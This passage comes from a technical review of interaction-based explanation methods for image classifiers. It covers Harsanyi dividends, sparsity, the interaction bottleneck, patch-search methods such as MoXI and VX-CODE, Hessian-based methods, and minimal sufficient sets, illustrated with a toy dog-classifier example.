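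ū(m) = Σ [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ] · Aₖ

with k running from 1 to M. The M totals therefore determine the whole curve ū. The second and third assumptions keep that curve from rising faster than a power of m, and Ren and colleagues derive from this that each total is at most of the order of nᵖ, apart from a correction to the exponent. If the dividends in a total don't largely cancel, only a limited number of them can exceed a given threshold. That number grows like a power of n, whereas the number of possible groups doubles with each added region.

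The proviso about cancelling matters because a small total can hide many large dividends of opposite sign. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes much looser in that case. The first assumption alone also greatly limits the number of nonzero dividends. If no group larger than three has an effect, a 49-region picture can have at most 19,649 of them.

Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to tasks that require stable answers on partly covered inputs, but stability alone doesn't guarantee sparsity. ANY ONE on ten regions keeps its full score until the last region is covered. It therefore meets the second and third assumptions as well as any rule could and fails only the first, yet none of its dividends is zero. Ren and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a classifier recognises the sky from any of several blue patches. They propose treating the whole "or" as one concept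 and removing it before counting. Rules that count regions are harder to describe compactly. "At least five of ten regions" has 638 nonzero dividends, or 386 nonzero OR effects if described with OR groups alone.

They also report that sparsity fails when a task depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, or when the masked scores contain random noise. The dividend of a group with |S| members combines 2^|S| scores, so its noise has 2^|S| times the variance of the noise in one score. For ten regions, the standard deviation is 32 times as large. Li and Zhang's search allows for this noise by letting each masked score shift, typically by up to 5% of the difference between the full and empty scores, if that shortens the list.

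### How short the lists are

Ren and colleagues checked their assumptions on three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten selected words in each. In 85–90% of the sentences, the average score rose steadily with the number of visible words, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible groups of words, an average of 29 to 51, depending on the model, had a dividend above 5% of the strongest one. The theoretical limit was much higher, at 184 to 293 groups. At this scale, the measurements support short lists much more strongly than the theorem does.

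In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured dividends in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, which they trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). Across these networks and two trained on tabular data, 80–95% of the dividends were almost zero. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) found about 20 to 80 strong groups per input in networks for images, tables and three-dimensional shapes. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) gives a similar figure for AND and OR effects together, typically no more than about 50 per input.

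These results make it unlikely that networks spread their evidence evenly over all possible groups, but they are less informative about how readable an explanation would be. Fifty effects among ten regions is already five times as many numbers as a saliency map needs, at one per region. Weak effects can also add up. If 970 groups each had 1% of the strongest group's effect, with the same sign, together they would outweigh it almost tenfold. An explanation that lists only the strong groups is therefore adequate only if those groups reproduce the masked scores without the rest.

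It is also uncertain how fast the lists grow with more regions. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports that the number of strong groups grows like n, the number of regions, raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.2. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives a power between 1.9 and 2.2. For 49 regions, ignoring constant factors, the first range gives 33 to 107 groups and the second about 1,600 to 5,200. Both are tiny compared with the 2⁴⁹ possible groups, but a person could read only the shorter list.

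*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates the same three conditions and defends them as common in practice. A well-trained network can often classify a partly covered input from the local information that remains, and interactions among very many inputs usually represent overfitted patterns, meaning quirks of the training data that don't recur in new data. The argument is plausible for photographs, where objects often block each other, but it is about typical networks, so each new classifier still has to be tested against the conditions.

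### The interaction bottleneck

Sparsity concerns the number of groups that matter, while Deng and colleagues study how much of the picture has to be visible for two regions to affect each other. For each order m, they average the pairwise difference over many selections of m other regions, take the absolute value for each pair, and average over pairs and pictures. They then divide by the mean over all orders to compare networks with different score ranges.

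Deng and colleagues tested convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and several ResNets, on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They also tested five vision transformers, among them ViT, DeiT and Swin, as well as networks for text, tables and three-dimensional shapes. Interaction strength typically followed a U-shaped curve. It was high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the regions were visible, and much lower around 50%. They call this weakness in the middle the interaction bottleneck. The U shape was present by the tenth pass through the training data and changed little afterwards.

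Their explanation is about how networks learn. Training changes a network's weights in the direction of a gradient, and part of that gradient comes from the interactions of each order. At order 0 there is only one possible context for a pair, the empty one, and at order n − 2 there is again only one, everything else. In between there are C(n − 2, m) contexts. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when averaged. On the assumption that they average to zero, Deng and colleagues prove that the learning strength at order m is proportional to

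(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

With ten regions, the strength at order 4 is about 7% of the strength at order 0, because the gradient is an average over 70 contexts. At order 8, the highest, the strength is 11% of its order-0 value. The formula therefore predicts that strength recovers only a little at high orders.

The prediction is far too extreme for realistic numbers of regions. With 49 regions, the middle orders would have less than a millionth of the strength of order 0. Deng and colleagues closely match the measured curves by replacing n with a much smaller effective number, arguing that networks learn highly redundant features. They may be right, but an adjustable number makes the formula easier to fit to a U-shaped curve, so the match is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks.

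Strong interactions could also produce a weak middle order, because the measurement averages the differences across contexts before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel. An ear and a nose might strengthen each other when most of the background is visible and substitute for each other when most of the dog is visible. Their average interaction could then be zero even though they interact strongly in almost every context. The bottleneck shows that middle-order interactions are weak on average, but networks may still combine regions non-additively when half the picture is visible.

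Zhou and colleagues counted more strong dividends for medium-sized groups than for small or large ones. They say this is compatible with Deng and colleagues' result, though the two may seem to conflict, because they measure different quantities. A dividend's size is the number of regions in its own group, while Deng and colleagues' order is the number of other regions visible around a pair. There are also more medium-sized groups. Ten regions, for example, form 252 groups of five but only 45 pairs.

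### Training towards low or high orders

Deng and colleagues also changed the balance of orders to see what followed. They compared masked scores for a smaller selection S₁, with a fraction r₁ of the regions, and a larger selection S₂ that contains it, with a fraction r₂. Their signal is the average of

v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)

If the evidence is additive and the empty score is zero, the larger selection's average score is r₂/r₁ times the smaller's, so the signal is zero. Any nonzero signal comes from interactions, mainly those of order up to r₂n. Adding a training term that rewards the network for classifying correctly from this signal alone strengthens interactions in the chosen range. A different term weakens them by rewarding the network for being unable to classify from the signal.

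To test for sensitivity to overall structure, the researchers covered either random parts of a picture or only its edges, which left the central object intact. Networks trained to suppress high-order interactions did about as well or better with random parts covered as with the edges covered. Networks trained to suppress low-order interactions did much better when only the edges were covered, as expected if they relied on the layout of the whole object.

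Suppressing high orders also reduced overfitting. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between test loss and training loss (the error measure that training minimises) was 1.75, compared with 2.98 for ordinary training and 3.35 when low orders were suppressed. But the network also fitted its training pictures less well, with a training loss of 0.226 against 0.006 and 0.011 for the other two. Deng and colleagues report that the final test accuracies were close. On tabular data, the low-order networks also better resisted small input changes designed to cause errors. In one comparison, their accuracy on inputs changed this way was 42%, against 38% for ordinary networks and 7% for high-order ones.

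This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the interactions deliberately. However, the extra training terms use masked inputs, so some of the tolerance of random covering relative to ordinary networks may come from training on masks. The contrast between the low-order and high-order networks is more convincing because both were trained on masked inputs.

Dividends show a similar pattern of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues found that the effects of larger groups differed more between training and test data than those of smaller groups. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tracks the groups through training, using ten randomly chosen patches per image. An untrained network has mostly medium-sized interactions, which are essentially noise. Training first removes these, leaving small groups, and then adds progressively larger ones. This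 second phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss starts to widen. A trained network may therefore encode some joint evidence that does not help it recognise new dogs.

### Cost, regions and the word "concept"

Computing every dividend requires a masked score for every selection of regions, and the 49-region picture has too many selections to score. Most of the evidence for sparsity therefore comes from inputs with about ten regions, since ten regions require only 1,024 runs of the network.

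Some researchers have tried to reduce the computation by estimating interactions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) approximates Shapley interactions for groups of any chosen size. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a compact model to scores from a sample of masked inputs and calculates the interactions from that model. On molecules, as few as 50 runs gave Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. The method assumes that distant atoms affect each other mainly through the atoms between them. In an image, a dog's ears and paws may interact without depending on the regions between them. Other methods search full images for a few important groups instead of measuring every group.

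Zhang's team went further and built a network whose interactions are known in advance. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each internal unit is active only if all the units feeding into it are active, so covering any region in its receptive field switches it off. The class score is a weighted sum of these units, and each weighted unit contributes to the dividend of exactly one group. A single run therefore gives exact Shapley values. But these values explain the new network, and finding them for an existing classifier still takes as much computation as before.

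The results also depend on the choice of regions. Suppose the classifier follows ANY TWO, but the ears and nose fall into one region. That region now scores 9 by itself, and the eyes add nothing whether or not that region is visible. The dividends are 9 for the combined region and 0 for everything else, so the evidence looks additive and the eyes look irrelevant. For some three-dimensional shapes, Li and Zhang used parts that were already labelled, such as the wheels and seat of a motorbike. Photographs usually lack such labels, and ten random patches may cut through an eye or combine it with the background. The decomposition is exact for any division, but each division gives a different set of interactions.

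The choice of score also affects the measured interactions. Zhang's team usually defines v as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. This equals the class logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(S) over the other classes. With three or more classes, that second term can create interactions even if every region adds a fixed amount to every logit. Some of the measured interactions may therefore come from the formula for the score, as in the softmax example.

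The most basic objection is to the team calling strong interactions "concepts", since any table of masked scores, even one filled with random numbers, has dividends that add up exactly. Li and Zhang raise this problem themselves and allow that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation". They propose four tests for real concepts: an input should have only a few, and each should recur in other inputs of the same class, recur in other networks trained for the task, and consistently favour a particular class. They report that trained networks generally passed these tests, except in extreme cases such as networks that had collapsed into nearly linear models.

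Passing these tests rules out random noise, but it doesn't show that a network contains a component for each group, because the dividends depend only on the masked scores. Two networks that respond to masking in the same way have the same dividends, however differently they work inside. Zhang's team concedes much of this. Zhou and colleagues say that their interactive concepts don't exactly match human ones. For example, a small ball and a large ball are equally easy for a person to understand, but the large one involves many more pixels and so counts as a more complex interaction. Ren, Zhang and colleagues accept that a network needn't have an explicit neuron for an AND group, and claim only that its output behaves as if the group were there. On that reading, "ears, nose and eyes" describes a pattern in how the score responds to masking, and finding where the network combines these features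 requires looking inside it.

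## Methods that search for groups of regions that matter together

A photograph cut into 16-pixel patches has 196 regions, far too many to compute every dividend. Several teams therefore search for a few important groups. Some look for a small set of regions that scores highly by itself, while others test whether the regions' effects are additive. A set can score highly without any interaction between its regions. Under SUM, for example, the three dog regions together score 9 because each adds 3.

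### Adding one patch at a time

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presents MoXI, a method that searches for high-scoring sets of patches. It starts from an empty picture, tries every patch alone, and keeps the one with the highest score for the correct class. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining patch gives the highest score together with those already chosen, until the classifier gives the right answer. A deletion version starts from the full picture and repeatedly removes the patch whose removal lowers the score most, until the answer is wrong.

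The link with interactions is a piece of algebra. If S is the set chosen so far, the gain from adding patch b is

v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) = [ v({b}) − v(∅) ] + [ v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v({b}) + v(∅) ]

The first bracket is what b contributes alone. The second is the pairwise difference between b and S, with S treated as a single region. A patch that repeats what S already shows may score well alone, but its interaction with S is negative, so the search does not select it. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with images of four handwritten digits, where the correct answer is the sum of the distinct digits, so 2, 2 and 1 make 3. Ranking patches by their individual scores can select the same digit twice, even though the second copy adds nothing to the sum.

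In the worst case, the search needs 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the classifier. It usually stops much sooner, after a median of 6 patches for insertion and 10 for deletion. The search took an average of 0.60 seconds for insertion and 1.34 seconds for deletion, compared with 17.9 seconds for estimated Shapley values.

The main experiment used a small vision transformer, ViT-T, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, about eight of them, accuracy was 90% when MoXI chose the patches, 25% when they were the ones with the highest Shapley values, and 2% when Grad-CAM chose them. Removing 10% of the patches cut accuracy to 16% when MoXI's deletion version chose them and to about 79% when Grad-CAM's ranking did. Sumiyasu and colleagues report similar results for DeiT-T, another transformer, and for ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

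These gaps are not very surprising, because MoXI picks patches by nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. It is more informative that MoXI also did better than a version that ranks patches by their individual scores alone, since both would choose the same order if the score were additive. The output still doesn't show which patches interact, because a patch can enter the set through either bracket. The search also sometimes stops when the correct class leads with very low confidence, and adding more patches may then change the answer.

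### When no single patch helps

Suppose the three dog regions sit among 46 background regions that have no effect. Under both ALL and ANY TWO, every region alone scores 0, so the first step of the insertion search is a 49-way tie. If the search breaks ties at random, it takes an average of 12.5 steps to add a dog region. Under ANY TWO, the next step adds a second dog region, and the final set has an average of 13.5 regions, although two would be enough. Under ALL, the search must add two dog regions by chance before adding the third can change the score, so the final set has an average of 26 regions instead of three.

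Deletion works better for ALL, since removing any dog region takes the score to 0. But it stops after that one region, so it doesn't show that the other two were also necessary. Under ANY TWO, deletion also starts with a tie, because hiding one region doesn't change the score.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) extends the search to several patches at a time. Its method, VX-CODE, explains object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. To score a masked picture, VX-CODE compares each proposed box with the original detection, multiplies the overlap of the boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities, and takes the highest result, which lies between 0 and 1. Yamauchi and colleagues found near-ties in practice, because single patches barely change the score when almost nothing is visible. For a photograph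 of a mug, adding one patch at a time missed the rim and handle early on, while adding two or three at a time found them.

On the 49-region picture, a pair search tries 1,176 pairs. Three of them score 9 under ANY TWO, so the search solves that rule at the first step. It doesn't solve ALL, because every pair scores 0 and it has to start with random pairs, ending up with about 15 regions on average. Searching triples would solve ALL but not a rule that needs four regions, and each increase in group size multiplies the number of combinations to try.

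To save time, VX-CODE forms combinations only from the 30 patches with the best individual scores, and it goes back to adding single patches once it has chosen 10% of the patches. For pairs, these shortcuts cut the time per detection from 768 seconds to 96 with almost no loss on the insertion and deletion tests. However, the shortlist depends on individual scores, which are all tied under ANY TWO. If ties are broken at random, a shortlist of 30 of the 49 regions includes at least two of the three dog regions only about two-thirds of the time, so the shortcut partly brings back the problem that pair search solves.

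Larger groups helped only slightly in the main tests, which used 1,000 detections for each combination of detector and dataset. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO photographs, VX-CODE's area under the insertion curve was 0.904, 0.906 and 0.909 when adding one, two and three patches at a time. The best competing method, SSGrad-CAM++, reached 0.871. On deletion, where lower is better, VX-CODE scored 0.052–0.053 and SSGrad-CAM++ 0.114. For the Faster R-CNN detector on PASCAL VOC, however, VX-CODE's best insertion score was 0.850, below the 0.890 for SSGrad-CAM++. Group size mattered somewhat more for objects that DETR misclassified, where the insertion score rose from 0.707 with single patches to 0.738 with groups of three.

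Yamauchi and colleagues also built a detector that relies on a known combination. About 70% of its training pictures had a square marker just outside the top right corner of the object's box. The rest showed objects without the marker, which training treated as background. Average precision was 83.4 on pictures with markers and 34.7 without, so the detector depended heavily on the marker as well as the object. VX-CODE highlighted both, while Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE, which averages over random masks, highlighted mainly the marker. For aeroplanes, VX-CODE had an insertion score of 0.891, against 0.658 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.680 for D-RISE. The other two methods did slightly better on deletion, because removing either the marker or the object is enough to spoil the detection. A deletion score therefore depends little on whether a method finds every part of a combination like ALL.

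A direct check on interactions took each method's top five patches in 300 COCO detections by DETR and measured the pairwise difference for every pair, with nothing else visible. The average was 0.051 for VX-CODE, 0.031 for D-RISE, 0.025 for SSGrad-CAM++ and 0.007 for Grad-CAM. VX-CODE's patches therefore reinforce each other more than the other methods' patches do, though 0.051 is modest on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that value may come from the score itself, since multiplying two terms and taking a maximum can both create interactions.

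*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* proposes two other ways to avoid starting with uninformative single regions. CoPAIR clusters neighbouring regions into coarse groups, scores each group, and tests pairs of the best ones. If the dog's whole face falls into one coarse group, CoPAIR solves ALL immediately, although the group may include background. TRACE fixes the size of the set in advance and samples many random sets of that size. It keeps the best-scoring ones and makes their regions more likely in the next round. No region has to help by itself, but TRACE must still find the first successful set by chance. Under ALL, a random set of three contains the whole dog once in 18,424 tries, and a random set of 20 about once in 16.

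### Testing whether effects add up

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which looks for interactions directly. For each pair of regions, such as superpixels, it computes the pairwise difference twice, once with everything else visible and once with everything else covered. It squares both values and averages them, so that opposite signs can't cancel. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs. If the ears interact with the nose and the nose with the eyes, all three form one group. Finally, it shows each group alone and scores it as v(group) − v(∅).

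Tsang and colleagues keep detection separate from scoring because the size of an interaction can misrepresent a group's effect on the prediction. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted sentiment, but together they may lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction is then positive, even though the two words together still lower the predicted sentiment.

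For the dog, the average squared difference is 0 under SUM, 40.5 under ALL and ANY ONE, and 81 under ANY TWO. Archipelago would report three separate regions worth 3 each for SUM, and one group worth 9 for each of the other rules. This output is more informative than a Shapley map, but a reader can't tell from the group's score whether the classifier needs all three regions or just one.

Checking only two contexts can also miss interactions. Suppose a classifier needs at least three of five regions. For any pair, the difference is 9 when one other region is visible, −9 when two are, and 0 when none or all three are. Archipelago checks only the cases with none or all three, so it would report five separate regions, each with a score of 0. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare. The interaction bottleneck measured by Deng and colleagues gives this assumption some support, but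 only for average interactions.

### From masks to second derivatives

A second derivative measures how the effect of changing one pixel depends on the value of another. It is the pairwise difference for very small changes. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of pixels. Differentiating one entry of the gradient gives a row of the Hessian, so a program can measure how one pixel interacts with all the others without testing thousands of masks.

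This doesn't work directly on a network built from rectifiers (ReLUs). A rectifier has a slope of 0 or 1, so the network's score is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. The second derivative is zero on every piece and undefined at the kinks, however strongly the regions interact. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore replace each rectifier with SoftPlus, log(1 + exp(cx))/c, which rounds off the kink. The network needs no retraining, and a larger c brings SoftPlus closer to the original rectifier.

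They also avoid relying on the curvature at the picture itself. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own output, which gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

for two different pixels i and j, where f is the class score, x is the picture and x′ the baseline. Janizek and colleagues show why the path matters with a network that gives a high score when exactly one of two features is on. With both on, the score is flat around the input, so the ordinary Hessian is zero there. The path from the baseline crosses the curved part, and Integrated Hessians reports a negative interaction. The difficulty is scale: a colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values and about 11 billion pairs.

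H-Sets, by Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, computes only a few rows of the Hessian. It works as follows:

1. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, divides the picture into segments. Integrated gradients then rank the pixels, and the top pixel in a segment becomes the seed.
2. The program computes the seed's second derivatives and adds pixels whose value exceeds +0.5. If there is still room, it repeats this from the newly added pixels. The limit is 2,000 pixels for ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
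3. It repeats the process from other segments until it has five sets.
4. It scores each set using gradients along a path from the baseline to the picture, and combines the results into one saliency map.

Mehrotra and colleagues say merging favours pixels in the same segment, but their pseudocode uses the segments only to choose seeds. They found SoftPlus noisy and used another smooth substitute, with a smoothing constant of 0.001.

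The rectifier formulas for the dog show what each detector responds to. In the table, each region's visibility is an input from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Archipelago, strength of any pair | Integrated Hessians, any pair (sharp-kink limit) | H-Sets, smoothed second derivative at the full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALL | 40.5 | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| ANY ONE | 40.5 | −1.10 | −0.001 |
| ANY TWO | 81 | 0.29 | −0.008 |

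Integrated Hessians distinguishes all four rules, although its values depend on how the score behaves when regions are partly visible. H-Sets would find no interaction under any of the rules, because every value in the last column is far below 0.5. The kinks lie where one or two regions are visible, and the curve is nearly flat at the full picture. A real network has many rectifiers, and some will be close to their kinks for any picture, so H-Sets does find pairs. But the strength of these local signals may not match how much the regions depend on each other when someone covers them.

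Because its threshold is positive, H-Sets also misses negative interactions, such as when one ear can replace the other. The sign of a raw second derivative is hard to interpret. If one pixel is brighter than the baseline and the other is darker, a negative second derivative means that the two changes reinforce each other. Integrated Hessians corrects for this by multiplying by the pixels' differences from the baseline, but the H-Sets threshold does not.

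### What the H-Sets score measures

To score a set, H-Sets samples subsets of its pixels. For each subset T, it computes the slope of the class score in the unit direction that moves only the pixels in T away from the baseline. It averages the absolute value of this slope along the path from the baseline to the full picture, then adds up the averages for the sampled subsets.

Mehrotra and colleagues present this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it adds only non-negative terms, whereas a dividend subtracts the effects of some subsets. Under SUM, each dog region has a slope of 3, so a subset of m regions contributes 3√m. Summed over the seven non-empty subsets, the score is 9 + 9√2 + 3√3, or about 26.9, although the trio's dividend is 0. The other three rules also give 26.9, because each region's slope is 9 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest. The score therefore can't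 distinguish joint evidence from additive evidence.

The example also contradicts two properties claimed for the method. The total should never exceed the change in the class score, but here it exceeds that change, which is 9. The method's score should also be linear, but it stays the same when the sign of the classifier's output is reversed, because the method takes an absolute value that the published proof omits.

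H-Sets might still produce useful maps. Mehrotra and colleagues tested it with ROAD, which removes the most important pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, and measures the damage to the prediction. Higher is better. The results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs include DeepLift, an older method that gives each pixel its own contribution:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV3 |
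|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Archipelago | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MoXI | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| DeepLift | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

H-Sets beat the other interaction methods on all four networks, but DeepLift, which doesn't look for interactions, beat H-Sets on two of them. On the bird photographs, H-Sets scored highest on every network, with 0.60–0.65 against 0.44–0.58 for DeepLift. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture, while integrated gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

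Mehrotra and colleagues also emphasise sparsity, which they measure with the Gini index. The index is 0 for a map that spreads importance evenly and close to 1 for a map that concentrates it in a few pixels. On MobileNet, H-Sets scored 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.85 with limits on set size of 250, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000. The limit explains almost all of this sparsity, because a map that gave equal importance to five full sets, and none to the rest of the 150,528 input values, would score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.83.

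Changing the interaction threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect on ROAD scores, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. Choosing seeds at random had a larger effect, lowering the ROAD score for VGG16 on bird photographs from 0.65 to 0.50. Much of the method's success may therefore come from the ordinary saliency map used to choose the seeds.

### Back to a single heatmap

H-Sets merges the groups it finds into one map, so a reader can no longer see which pixels belonged together. VX-CODE's maps have a similar problem. The first patch gets a value of 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the score reached before it was added, so patches added after the detector has recovered its detection are faint.

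If the dog's score is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a pair search under ANY TWO happens to choose the ears and nose, the map gives 1 to each of them and 0 to the eyes. A classifier that requires both the ears and the nose and ignores the eyes produces the same map. Archipelago's list of groups would distinguish the two classifiers, because it would put all three regions in one group under ANY TWO, but would separate the eyes from the ears and nose for the other classifier.

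Selecting the regions with the highest values can also leave out a whole group. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, give an example that also applies to image regions. Three regions together add 2 to the score, and two others together add 1. The Shapley values are 2/3 for each of the three and 1/2 for each of the two, so a list of the top three regions omits the pair. They propose a selection rule that reserves a place for the pair. This makes the list more representative, but one member of the pair adds nothing to the score without the other.

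## The case that a decision rests on several sufficient combinations of parts

A heatmap has one number per pixel, so it can't express "ears and nose, or nose and eyes". A list of alternative sets of regions can, with each set enough by itself for the classifier's decision. Logicians call this form, an "or" of several "ands", disjunctive normal form. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) argue for it in *One Explanation is Not Enough* because an image may contain several such sets and a single heatmap may show only one. In their photograph of a goldfinch, a network confidently recognises the bird from any of three different areas. Li (2021) recalls in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* that the team's earlier work on heatmaps led them to notice how often a classifier could reach a confident prediction in more than one way.

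### What counts as enough

Let p(S) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original class when only the regions in S are visible, and p(N) the probability for the whole picture. S is a minimal sufficient set if

p(S) ≥ 0.9 · p(N), and p(T) < 0.9 · p(N) for every smaller set T inside S

The first condition makes the set sufficient, and the second excludes regions not needed for sufficiency. Shitole and colleagues black out the hidden regions in their main experiments.

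Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, had proposed a similar definition with a fixed threshold for the score, and worked out which sets it produces for simple scoring rules. If the score is the highest of several groups' scores, and each group can pass the threshold alone, each group becomes a separate set. If the score is the lowest of the groups' scores, one set contains all the groups. If the score is the sum of the regions' contributions, the first set consists of the regions with the largest contributions, just enough of them to reach the threshold.

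For the three-region dog, the answer depends on whether the 90% threshold applies to the logit or the probability. The last column assumes, as in the earlier softmax example, that "cat" is the only other class and its logit stays at 0.

| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets, 90% of the logit | Minimal sufficient sets, 90% of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | all three regions together | each region alone |
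| ALL | all three regions together | all three regions together |
| ANY ONE | each region alone | each region alone |
| ANY TWO | each pair | each pair |

When computed from logits, the sufficient sets identify ANY ONE and ANY TWO, which Shapley values cannot do. But they cannot distinguish SUM from ALL, because the only sufficient set for either is the full set of regions. Two regions score 6 under SUM and 0 under ALL, but both scores are below the threshold of 8.1, so both count as insufficient.

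*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) recommends reading sufficient sets together with Shapley values. In one of its examples, a simple model scores a film review that contains the words "nice" and "good". Their Shapley values, 0.4 and 0.3, don't show whether the model needs both words. The only minimal sufficient set is "nice", which shows that it doesn't need both. Using the two methods together still can't distinguish SUM from ALL, however, because their Shapley values are also identical.

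With probabilities, SUM looks like ANY ONE instead, because a single dog region raises the probability to 0.95. If there were 999 other classes with logits of 0, SUM would again need all three regions. For an additive classifier, the size of the sufficient sets therefore depends partly on the number of other classes and their logits.

Testing several thresholds on the logit would distinguish SUM from the other three rules. As the threshold falls, SUM's sets shrink from all three regions to pairs (at two-thirds of the full score) and then to single regions (at one-third). The sets for the other rules stay the same at every threshold.

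### Searching a 7-by-7 grid

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest provably sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks in general, which makes an exact search impractical. Shitole and colleagues instead test masked pictures, and divide each picture into 49 patches to limit the number of combinations. They then use beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising sets at a time (the beam width, w).

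1. Average an existing saliency map over each patch, and start with the w highest-ranked patches as separate one-patch sets.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it lacks.
3. Run the classifier on the resulting masked pictures, and keep the w sets with the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the sets meet the definition above.

With a beam width of 15, each round needs up to 225 runs of the classifier. Reaching ten patches takes about 2,000 runs, whereas testing every possible ten-patch set would take 8.2 billion. However, the search depends on the saliency map, since a ten-patch set can include only patches from the map's top 24. Under ANY TWO, where gradient and occlusion maps are zero everywhere, the search would find a useful combination only by luck.

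Carter and colleagues search in the opposite direction. They start with the full input and repeatedly hide the region whose removal lowers the score least, until nothing is left. They then restore the regions in reverse order until the score passes the threshold. Finding one set in a 49-patch picture takes 1,225 runs and doesn't require a saliency map. If the three dog regions sit among 46 irrelevant ones, this search finds exactly those three regions under ALL and one pair of them under ANY TWO. The insertion search described in the previous section ended with an average of 26 regions under ALL and 13.5 under ANY TWO.

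To find further sets, Carter and colleagues hide each set they find and search again, so no two sets can share a region. Under ANY TWO, the search reports only one of the three sufficient pairs, because once it has found and hidden the ears and nose, the eyes alone are not enough.

Shitole and colleagues ran their beam search on VGG with all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. About 80% of the pictures had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, which is about a fifth of the picture's area. When they added patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or by I-GOS, their own optimisation-based heatmap, 10 patches were enough for only about 50% of the pictures. The search averaged 28 seconds per picture at a beam width of 15, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM and 5 for I-GOS.

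Part of the gap between 80% and 50% arises because a heatmap supplies only one ten-patch set per picture, while beam search tries many and keeps whichever passes the test. But if evidence were additive and a heatmap ranked the patches perfectly, no search could beat its top ten. So the heatmaps rank patches badly, the patches interact, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

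Shitole and colleagues take the 80% figure as evidence that networks usually classify from local information. But the ten patches don't have to touch, so a set may combine an ear on one side of the picture with a tail on the other. A small set may also be enough because the probability is already close to its maximum, as for SUM in the table. The 80% figure shows that much of a typical picture is unnecessary, which is compatible with both additive and joint evidence. Later work, such as *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), uses the same threshold and grid to compare architectures. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) examines sufficient sets that look meaningless to people.

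### How many alternatives a picture has

The argument for explaining a decision with a list of sufficient sets is strongest if most images have several. Shitole and colleagues report about two per image when the sets cannot share any patches and about five when they can share one, but the figures are inconsistent across their tables.

For a beam width of 15 and no shared patches, one table gives a mean of 1.87 sets and a most common number of 2. The other table shows one set for 79% of pictures, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%. By these percentages, the most common number is 1 and the mean is about 1.2. The remaining 3% of pictures can't account for the difference in means, because they would need about 23 sets each. That would make the variance at least 13, but the reported variance is 1.01. The tables also conflict when one shared patch is allowed. The first gives a mean of 4.51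 and a most common number of 3, but the second shows a single set for 59% of pictures. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

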